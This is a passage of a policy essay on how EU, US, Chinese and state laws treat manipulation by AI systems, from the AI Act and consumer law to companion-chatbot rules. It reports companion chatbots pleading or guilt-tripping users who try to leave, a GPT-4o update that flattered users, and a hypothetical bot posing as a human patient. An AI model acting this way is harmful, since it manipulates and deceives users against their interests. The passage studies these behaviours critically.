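A manipulative message falls outside the prohibition if it fails any one of the conditions. An authority has to find a prohibited technique, show that it was likely to distort people's decisions, and connect this to a serious injury or loss. The first two are hard to prove when software writes a new message for each person. The third excludes messages that are dishonest or unfair but not tied to serious harm, as it did with versions D and F.

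If an app tricks two million people into paying €4 each for something they don't want, the total loss is €8 million, but nobody has lost much. The European Commission lists the number of victims as a factor, but it also writes that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case." The natural reading is that a large number of victims can make a serious harm worse but can't make a €4 loss serious.

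Elections raise a similar difficulty. A campaign's lies could change who governs a country, but it would be hard to identify a physical, psychological or financial harm to any of the voters who believed them. The Commission mentions harm to society mainly as something that can accompany harm to individuals.

Defenders of the Act can reply that it was meant to work alongside other laws, which its bans leave in place. A practice that Article 5 allows can still be illegal. Consumer law, for instance, has no threshold of significant harm, so it could apply to the €4 trick. A high threshold also makes sense when the penalty can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. If the same penalty applied to every misleading text, companies might stop sending useful texts too.

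This reply is convincing for businesses that mislead their customers. It is weaker for version D, because consumer law regulates traders, and a public clinic offering a free vaccine may not be one. Manipulation by public bodies, charities or campaigners is therefore more likely than the same manipulation by a shop to fall outside both the AI Act and consumer law.

### Telling people that it is a machine

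Article 50 of the Act sets transparency duties that apply however much or little harm a system causes. The first requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. Version F breaks this rule because Sam is a chatbot posing as a patient. A health service that puts such a chatbot into service under its own name counts as its provider.

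Versions D and E don't hold a conversation, so this duty probably doesn't apply to them. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output in a machine-readable format, but a patient reading her phone won't see the mark. Article 50 requires visible disclosure of deepfakes and of some AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. A private reminder to one patient is unlikely to count as either.

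The Act also creates a duty to tell people when a system is recognising their emotions. It defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so the duty probably doesn't cover version E, where the health service's software worked from typed questions. The chatbot in Wei and colleagues' experiment is much more likely to be covered, because it received data on heart rate and pupil size.

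The European Commission regards visible labels as a way to reduce deception, but not as a complete defence. It accepts that a chatbot could still manipulate people who know it is a chatbot, and that Article 5 could then apply. The labelling experiment by Gallegos and colleagues supports this caution, since the AI label barely changed how persuasive the messages were.

### Manipulation as a systemic risk

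The Act also regulates the models that such systems run on. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning those that could affect the whole EU. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) quotes a Commission list of these risks that includes "harmful manipulation", along with chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks.

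The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet this duty. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Companies that sign it agree to test their models for this risk, decide whether the risk is acceptable, add safeguards and report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. OpenAI signed the Code, so it has agreed to assess manipulation even though its Preparedness Framework no longer includes persuasion.

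The Code covers some of what Article 5 misses. Under the Code, a company has to consider how its model could harm an electorate before anyone uses it that way, and nobody has to identify a voter who was harmed. But the Code is voluntary, and companies can meet the duty by other means. It also addresses large-scale harm, so a model could pass every test under the Code and still write version D for a clinic.

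### The law in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It left the two manipulation bans unchanged. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the same law postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, while most of Article 50 took effect on schedule. The exception was the requirement for machine-readable marking, which systems already on the market had four extra months to meet. That period ended on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

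| Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Machine-readable marking, Article 50 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Systemic-risk duties for the most capable models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement a year later | €15 million or 3% |

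The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones. Each country decides whether and how much its authorities can fine public bodies, so the health service might not be fined at all.

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office alone supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. It would handle a complaint about OpenAI's own chatbot, while a national authority would handle one about the health service. If a national authority suspects a violation by a system the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

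Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes procedural rules, still in draft, under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for a fine, up to a maximum of ten years.

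No Article 5 case about manipulation seems to have become public by early December 2026, although authorities can investigate without announcing it. No court has therefore had to decide how literally to read "purposefully", or whether many small losses can add up to significant harm. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the Act's first enforcement test, in October 2026, to incidents at AI laboratories.

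## How do consumer, platform and election rules apply to automated messages?

Other laws forbid much of the manipulation that isn't harmful enough to fall under the AI Act's ban, but most apply only to certain senders. Consumer law covers businesses, platform law covers platforms, and election law covers campaigns. A private pharmacy that used the invented shortage in version D to sell flu jabs would break the law throughout the EU, but a public clinic could send its patients the same message and quite possibly break none of these rules.

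### Selling by unfair means

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) covers anything a trader does that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. It bans a list of practices in all circumstances. Other practices are illegal if they are misleading or aggressive, or if they fall short of professional diligence and materially distort consumers' behaviour.

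Material distortion means almost the same here as in the AI Act, except that the affected decision must be a "transactional decision" and nobody has to show significant harm.

A transactional decision is any decision about whether and how to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to use a contractual right. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Italian supermarket's leaflet for a cheap laptop that a customer couldn't find in the shop. The Court held that even the decision to enter the shop was transactional. By the same reasoning, a deceptive text could be illegal because it gets people to open a booking page, even if they don't book.

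A commercial practice can be misleading even if the trader didn't intend to deceive anyone and only one customer was affected. In 2015 the Court considered a Hungarian cable company that had told a customer the wrong end date for his billing period, which left him paying two providers for a while. It held that this isolated mistake was a misleading practice. The ruling matters for language models because they make this kind of mistake in individual conversations. A pharmacy whose chatbot misstates a price to one customer can't excuse itself by saying that the error was unintentional.

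Versions D and F would be easy cases if a pharmacy sent them. The blacklist includes rushing people by falsely claiming that a product will be available only for a very limited time, and posing as a consumer. An authority wouldn't have to prove that either message impaired anyone's judgement.

### An average reader who never got the message

For most practices that aren't on the blacklist, authorities consider the effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This is a legal standard rather than a statistical average, so a court can apply it without a survey. It protects traders from liability for every careless reading of an advert, which is fair when a shop shows everyone the same poster.

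The average-consumer standard works badly for version E, the text about lying awake at night. A circumspect reader might be unaffected by it, but the software sent it to a patient it had identified as anxious, and chose the words because of how she differs from the average. A trader that has inferred a customer's weakness can hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen her reaction.

The directive partly allows for this. As under the AI Act, authorities can consider the average member of a targeted group. They must also consider groups that are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could have foreseen the effect. But these groups must be clearly identifiable, and software can target a single person who fits no named category. That person's vulnerability can also change within days, as when a patient is vulnerable on Monday night but not on Thursday morning.

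In a 2024 case about an Italian lender that offered loans and insurance together, the Court accepted that cognitive biases can impair even the average consumer's decisions. This makes the standard more realistic, but it is still based on an average consumer rather than the individual concerned.

*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that vulnerability online depends on the situation. Exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can change how anyone responds to pressure, and companies can infer these states from behaviour. The DSA Observatory's policy brief *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposes that exploiting such a vulnerability should itself breach the trader's duty of professional diligence. An authority could then look at what the trader knew and how it used that knowledge. Company records make this easier to establish than how a hypothetical reader would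 react.

### Rules for platforms

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it sold "verified" blue ticks without meaningfully checking who was behind the accounts.

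The article does not apply to practices that the consumer directive or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers, so it excludes many of the tricks companies use to sell things or collect data. It also binds only platforms, meaning services that publish content at their users' request, so it does not cover a clinic's text messages or a shop's own website.

Article 26 requires platforms to tell users that something is an advert, who paid for it and the main criteria for showing it to them. It also forbids adverts based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions. Unlike consumer law, it covers adverts that sell nothing. If the health service paid a social network to show version E to people whose activity suggested an anxiety disorder, the network would probably have to refuse.

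The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) finds that the Act has so far not made it clearer whether large platforms' measures stop their advertising systems from harming users and society.

### Rules for personal data

The GDPR applies to public bodies, charities and campaigns as well as companies, which makes it the most useful of these laws against version E. It requires organisations to use personal data fairly, and EU data protection authorities interpret this as ruling out uses that are unexpected, misleading or unjustifiably harmful. It also requires them to collect data for specific purposes and not to reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes. This is close to Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity.

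Health data has extra protection, and the Court of Justice has held that this protection covers sensitive facts an organisation infers. The health service would therefore need a specific justification for using its guess that a patient is anxious. It could argue that the GDPR allows the use of health data for preventive medicine. That is a good defence for texting people because they have asthma, but a weak one for version E, because the patient's anxiety doesn't affect whether she needs the vaccine.

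The GDPR limits profiling but doesn't ban it. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their health or interests. People can refuse profiling for direct marketing. They also have a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a loan has such an effect, but choosing which reminder to send them usually doesn't.

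The GDPR also offers little protection against a lie that requires hardly any data. The clinic needs only phone numbers, which it already holds lawfully, to send version D to every adult patient.

### Rules for political advertising

Since October 2025, EU Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has required each political advert to carry a label stating its sponsor's name, the election or law it concerns, and whether the sender used targeting. The regulation covers messages by or for parties and candidates, and messages by anyone else that are designed to influence a vote or legislation. It also applies when a campaign sends the messages itself instead of buying advertising space.

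A campaign may use personal data to target people online only if it collected the data from them and they explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. It may not profile them using sensitive data, even with consent. A campaign chatbot that stored a voter's remarks about her pension and used them to choose her next message would probably need her explicit consent. Because the targeting rules cover only online advertising, a campaign might argue that they don't apply to ordinary text messages.

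Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts in the EU rather than comply with its rules on them. This removes a great deal of paid targeting, but small parties that would have followed the rules also lose a cheap way to reach voters.

The regulation leaves the content of adverts to national law, so a correctly labelled advert can frighten or mislead voters without breaching the regulation. The regulation also excludes opinions that people express in a personal capacity and most official information from public authorities. It doesn't apply to a charity's texts recommending a flu jab, but it would apply if the charity texted people asking them to support a bill making the jab compulsory for care workers, because that message aims to influence legislation.

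### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the consumer directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The proposal is not yet law, as the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to negotiate it. The regulation would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

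Article 10 would ban interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface. A shop's chatbot would presumably count as part of its interface. A plain text message might not count, but the Commission would keep the directive's general rules on misleading and aggressive practices, which already cover text messages.

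The proposal would also add ten digital tricks to the blacklist, including fake notifications, false claims of low stock, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* also lists presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. The wording that shamed people for refusing the BeanStocks investment could therefore become illegal even without proof that it worked. The Commission could extend this part of the list without a new law.

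**Advertising and prices.** Article 12 would forbid traders to use profiling to target adverts if they know with reasonable certainty that the person is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), a news summary, describes the ban on using sensitive data more narrowly, as a ban on exploiting it in harmful ways. Article 13 would forbid traders to personalise prices for customers they know are minors or vulnerable if those prices are reasonably likely to cause harm. Traders wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out.

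In its impact assessment, the Commission preferred a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, Article 12 doesn't include that ban. Suppose a payday lender noticed that a customer checks her bank balance several times a night, and timed its adverts accordingly. Her bank balance isn't sensitive data in the legal sense, so Article 12 might not apply. An authority would then have to rely on the general rules and show that the adverts were aggressive or distorted her decision.

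Those general rules would widen the test of who is vulnerable. Alongside disability, age and credulity, it would include any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal discusses the subject under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough". Because the circumstance has to be grave, a recent bereavement would probably qualify, but a habit of worrying about flu might not.

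**AI agents.** Articles 26 and 27 concern software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf. When first using an agent, people would have to choose whether to approve every contract, approve only some kinds (such as those above a certain price), or let the agent act alone. They could change this setting at any time. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to give the price and the seller's identity. Dolejš reports that Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the impact assessment draws on, sees the duty to inform consumers as a way to prevent "double agents". An agent that secretly favoured one pharmacy chain could distort a consumer's purchases without showing her a misleading message.

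The Commission could itself fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for infringements widespread across the EU. This is the main reason for turning the directive into a regulation, since the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly.

### Too little, too much or already illegal?

*EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, a statement by the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), supports the proposal because it would set clear limits. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of reactions from German researchers, Busch calls it the largest reform of consumer law in 20 years and thinks it fits well with existing laws. But he sees a gap in the rule that a free trial can become a paid contract only if the customer confirms at the end. A company could avoid the rule by charging €1 for the trial.

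The technology companies' main objection is that the law already covers these harms. Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others made this argument during the public consultation. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but replies that this hasn't stopped it from spreading. A case under the general rules requires a long argument about the average consumer, whereas an authority can check a screenshot against a blacklist of prohibited practices. BEUC cites a 2022 study for the Commission in which 97 per cent of the most popular websites and apps contained at least one dark pattern. This suggests that the law isn't preventing these designs, even if the companies are right that its wording covers them.

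Other critics object to relying on consumers to protect themselves. Under Article 17, services would have to let people switch off features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal expects a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that tire people out. The research on defaults supports this criticism, because people tend to keep a default even after someone explains it to them.

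Dachwitz's *Eine verpasste Chance* ("a missed chance", 2026) argues that the proposal ignores the tracking and data trade behind online advertising. Netzpolitik.org, the digital rights site where Dachwitz writes, had found advertisers' categories ranging from "Moms who shop like crazy" to gambling addiction. This criticism matters most for messages like version E, because a rule about what a message may exploit is hard to enforce when each person sees something different. A rule against building the profile would stop the sender earlier.

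### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choice. If a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. A message written for one person therefore poses much the same difficulty for the FTC as it does for EU authorities.

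A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. This is an outcome test, like the AI Act's requirement of significant harm, but under the FTC's policy a small harm to many people can be substantial. A trick that cost two million people €4 each could therefore be unfair. The test is also partly about process, because whether people could reasonably avoid a charge depends on how well it was hidden.

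In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it used confusing checkout pages to enrol people in Prime who hadn't knowingly agreed, and then made it hard to leave. Joining could take one or two clicks, while cancelling online took at least six, across four pages with fifteen options. Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. The FTC relied on Section 5 and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires companies to disclose a subscription's terms before taking payment details, get informed consent and offer a simple way to cancel.

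The judge ruled before the trial that Amazon had broken the second law by collecting payment details before disclosing the terms. Amazon settled in September 2025, a few days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. It also had to replace wording like "No, I don't want Free Shipping" with a clear button for declining Prime.

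Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, the FTC can't go straight to court for refunds under Section 5 alone, so in this case it needed the more specific law to get money back. It also didn't have to define manipulation under that law, because a company breaks the rule if it asks for a card number before stating the price, whatever customers were thinking. In Europe, Amazon had already agreed in 2022 to let people cancel Prime in two clicks, after complaints from consumer groups.

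The FTC has been less consistent about AI. In September 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews from almost no information. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. Rytr accepted an order to stop offering the service. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order because it considered the original complaint inadequate and the order a burden on innovation. Also in 2024, the FTC brought a case against DoNotPay for advertising its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like one. Neither case was about a chatbot manipulating a customer in conversation. The FTC came closer to this in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies to explain how they monitor companion chatbots.

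### Why political persuasion gets more protection

In the United States, the First Amendment doesn't protect false or misleading commercial advertising, but it gives political speech, including campaign adverts, its strongest protection. A law that restricts political speech because of its content must serve a compelling government interest and go no further than necessary. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received military medals, and refused to treat false statements as a category outside the First Amendment.

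In 2024, California passed a law against deceptive AI-made content about candidates in the months around an election. The maker of a parody video that imitated Kamala Harris's voice sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law, then struck it down in 2025. The law exempted labelled parody, but the required label was so large that it would have filled the video's screen.

The case for this protection is that somebody would otherwise have to decide which political messages are manipulative, and officials have a stake in the answer. A government could call an opponent's frightening advert about hospital closures manipulative and its own frightening advert informative. In the levers and election experiments, chatbots persuaded people mainly with factual claims, some of them wrong, so a ban on persuasive political chatbots would suppress many true arguments along with the false ones.

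The Supreme Court has indicated that states may ban messages intended to mislead people about when or how to vote. Such a ban would cover a chatbot that a campaign set up to give the wrong polling date, though probably not one that did so by mistake. Courts have also upheld rules that require political adverts to name their sponsors.

Other rules regulate how a message is delivered. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million for disguising the number they came from. The commission also confirmed that robocall law requires the recipient's consent for calls with AI-generated voices. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, so the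 rule about phone numbers proved easier to enforce in his case than the laws against deceiving voters.

A California law in force since 2019 combines the two approaches. It forbids people to use an online bot that hides its artificial identity in order to deceive someone into buying something or voting a certain way. The law wouldn't apply to Sam, the bot in version F, because the vaccine is free and nobody is voting, even though Sam hides what it is and lies about having had the jab.

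### When nobody is selling anything

European consumer law has the same limit. The Digital Fairness Act would not remove it, because the proposal covers dark patterns and profiling only where they are commercial practices towards consumers. The table shows how EU rules in force in December 2026 would apply if different senders used the tactics in versions D, E and F.

| Sender | D: false scarcity | E: inferred anxiety | F: bot posing as a patient |
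|---|---|---|---|
| Private pharmacy selling the vaccine | On the consumer blacklist | GDPR, and perhaps the ban on aggressive practices | On the consumer blacklist |
| Public service offering it free | Probably no specific ban | GDPR | AI Act's duty to disclose the bot |
| Charity recommending the free vaccine | Probably no specific ban | GDPR | AI Act's duty to disclose the bot |
| Campaign using the same tactic on voters | National election law, if anything | GDPR and the political advertising rules | AI Act's duty, and a label naming the sponsor |

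It is uncertain whether consumer law covers the public service, since public bodies aren't automatically exempt. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that a German public health insurance fund was a trader when it misled members about the cost of leaving. But that fund competed for members who could take their contributions elsewhere. A clinic that invites its own patients to have a free vaccine has no competitor and charges nothing, so it is harder to call its text a commercial practice or the patient's decision a transaction.

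The FTC Act has a similar gap, because it doesn't apply to government agencies or to most genuine charities. States can prosecute charities that raise money by fraud, but that power wouldn't cover a charity that falsely claims there is a vaccine shortage without asking for donations. The First Amendment restricts what the government may do to other speakers but doesn't require the government to tell the truth.

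Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had run hundreds of fake social media accounts during the Covid-19 pandemic, many posing as Filipinos, to discredit China's Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines. The accounts used the same trick as Sam to discourage vaccination. Consumer law didn't cover them, because the military wasn't selling a rival vaccine.

Medical law doesn't cover this deception either. A nurse must get the patient's consent before giving the injection, and will normally explain its benefits and side effects. If the explanation is accurate, the consent is probably valid, even though the patient came in only because of a false warning about supplies. The lie affected the patient's decision to attend, but consent law mainly covers the decision to have the injection.

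There are some reasons to treat public bodies and charities differently. They don't profit from each booking, voters can remove a government that misleads them, and a clinic needs to send urgent warnings without asking a lawyer. But patients can't vote a government out over a false text if they never discover it was false, and an exemption for urgent warnings need not cover invented ones. Banning a clinic from lying about how much stock it has also wouldn't require courts to judge political opinions.

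A regulator can apply one standard to different kinds of sender. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, for example, enforces an industry code on accuracy that covers both government and commercial adverts, but not those meant to influence votes. In 2010 it ruled against two government adverts on climate change because they stated predictions about extreme weather with more certainty than the science supported. The government had to withdraw the exaggerated claims, even though it was right that the climate was warming.

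## What may companion chatbots not do to keep their users?

Consumer, platform and election laws mostly depend on who sends a message, but several newer laws apply specifically to companion chatbots. Companies that sell these chatbots earn money from subscriptions, extras and adverts, so they gain when people keep talking. Their interests are most likely to conflict with a user's when she tries to leave.

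### How the apps answer a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, so the company can tell they are about to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in 23 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of conversations on two newer systems. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular companion apps. After four exchanges, it sent a farewell such as "It's time for me to head out". The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app and grouped the manipulative ones under six tactics. On five of the apps, 37 per cent of replies contained at least one tactic, with rates from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellbeing service called Flourish, used none, which lowers the average across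 all six to 31 per cent.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults to test whether the tactics work. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then had to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five tactics copied from the apps. People could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Messages they sent |
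|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Physical restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
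| Guilt about abandoning the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on with the conversation | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a reply could contain several tactics. The most common tactic is also one of the mildest, since a human friend might say "You're leaving already?" out of politeness. So the 37 per cent includes many replies that some people would not call manipulative. The delays were also short, but an app can repeat the tactic at every goodbye.

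### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why the promise of "one more thing" kept people talking. Anger was linked to more messages and more words, but not to more time, which suggests angry people sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effects. Guilt might matter more with a companion someone has known for months than with one they met 15 minutes earlier.

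In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57.

Politeness also kept people talking. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the user had replied to one of the tactics. About 43 per cent of these users replied politely, and some comforted the chatbot or offered to return later. It is sensible to be courteous when saying goodbye to a person, because their feelings could be hurt. A chatbot that pleads exploits this habit, much as a false shortage exploits people's sensible response to real ones.

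The researchers in this experiment had told people to say goodbye, so staying did not necessarily go against what they wanted, even though it might look like a choice against their own stated preference under Bogliacino and colleagues' transaction test. But three-quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, which suggests that many did want to go.

The promise of "one more thing" held people longest and also seemed to provoke the least backlash. When 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges, the pleading and the physical restraint made them more inclined to abandon the app and warn others about it. The promise had neither effect, although readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild dark pattern had a similar advantage. Companies that drop only the tactics users complain about may keep the most effective one.

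### Flattery

People dislike being told they can't leave but often enjoy flattery, so a company is even less likely to hear complaints about flattery. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days users were sharing screenshots in which the model praised absurd business ideas and supported someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

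OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. The update did well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

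Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the model to flatter users. It learned to because people reward flattery, much as AdLlama learned to write whatever got clicks. People also give a thumbs-up to praise they don't deserve, so a thumbs-up doesn't show that a reply was good for them, though it may seem a better sign than a click. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot made them surer they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

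On Noggle's account, flattery is manipulative when it gives someone a false belief about herself or her plans. This makes manipulative flattery harder to identify than a plea to stay. A reviewer often can't tell from "That's a brilliant idea" alone whether the chatbot is flattering the user or giving useful feedback, because that depends on whether the idea is good.

### Twelve features in New York

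Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not offer to users under 18. A chatbot has such a feature if, at any point in a conversation, it does one of the following:

- suggests that it is human, alive or experiencing human emotions;
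- claims a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure;
- presents its output as personal opinions or emotional appeals;
- engages in flattery or sycophancy;
- raises the user's emotions without being asked, beyond a direct response;
- uses health or personal information that the user gave over 12 hours ago or in an earlier session;
- deceives minors about being a machine without feelings;
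- simulates companionship or deceives minors in some other way that the attorney general has prohibited by regulation;
- promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse;
- encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help;
- puts engagement above its own safety guardrails;
- produces sexually explicit material.

The law covers almost any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, including general assistants such as ChatGPT. It exempts businesses' internal tools, as well as systems for customer service, research or technical help that can't respond on other subjects. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

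A companion that told a 15-year-old "Please don't leave, I need you!" would break at least two of these rules. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" might break none, because the companion claims no feelings or relationship, and the rule about engagement applies only when engagement overrides a safety guardrail. The second message uses the most effective tactic in the experiment, which New York may therefore have left legal.

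### China, California and the European Union

China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, protect adults as well as children. They cover services that imitate a person's character and style to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not work assistants or customer service. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not aim to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them addicted. Providers also may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative.

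According to the full translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 19 requires a provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, including by typing a keyword, and forbids it from obstructing the exit by continuing the conversation. If a typed farewell counts as such a request, Article 19 prohibits all six tactics, including the promise of one more thing.

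The same day, China's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down the companions that their users had built, after about ten days' notice. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes people mourning chatbots modelled on dead relatives, and others angry at losing a companion they had talked to daily for two years. Some parents were relieved. A rule against dependency can hurt people who are already dependent, so regulators should require companies to phase companions out gradually.

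California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, does less to limit how companion chatbots keep their users. Operators must disclose that a companion is AI when a reasonable person might think it is human, and must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that slot machines use, but legislators removed that restriction. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that people harmed by a violation can sue.

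Another California law, signed in September 2026, requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Just Security reports that Oregon and Washington have passed laws against messages that simulate abandonment, but only for minors. Both laws take effect in January 2027.

The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Article 14 covers companion and general chatbots that minors can use. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that providers would have to avoid designs that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a minor had told it in earlier conversations unless safety required it. The European Parliament and the Council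 still have to negotiate the proposal.

| Rule | Who is protected | Main limit on keeping users | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B | Minors, and in practice adults who haven't shown their age | Twelve named features | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| China's measures | Everyone, with extra rules for minors and the elderly | No obstructing exit; no design aimed at addiction | In force since 15 July 2026 |
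| California SB 243 | Everyone, with extra rules for minors | Disclosure and, for known minors, reminders to take a break | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Minors | No design likely to create emotional dependency | Proposal |

### Naming a feature instead of proving harm

The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability requires an authority to show both distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, even when the victim is a child. Keeping someone in a chat for another 80 seconds would hardly meet that standard. New York's attorney general needs only a transcript in which the chatbot told a minor that it was lonely, and doesn't have to show that the child believed it, stayed longer or suffered.

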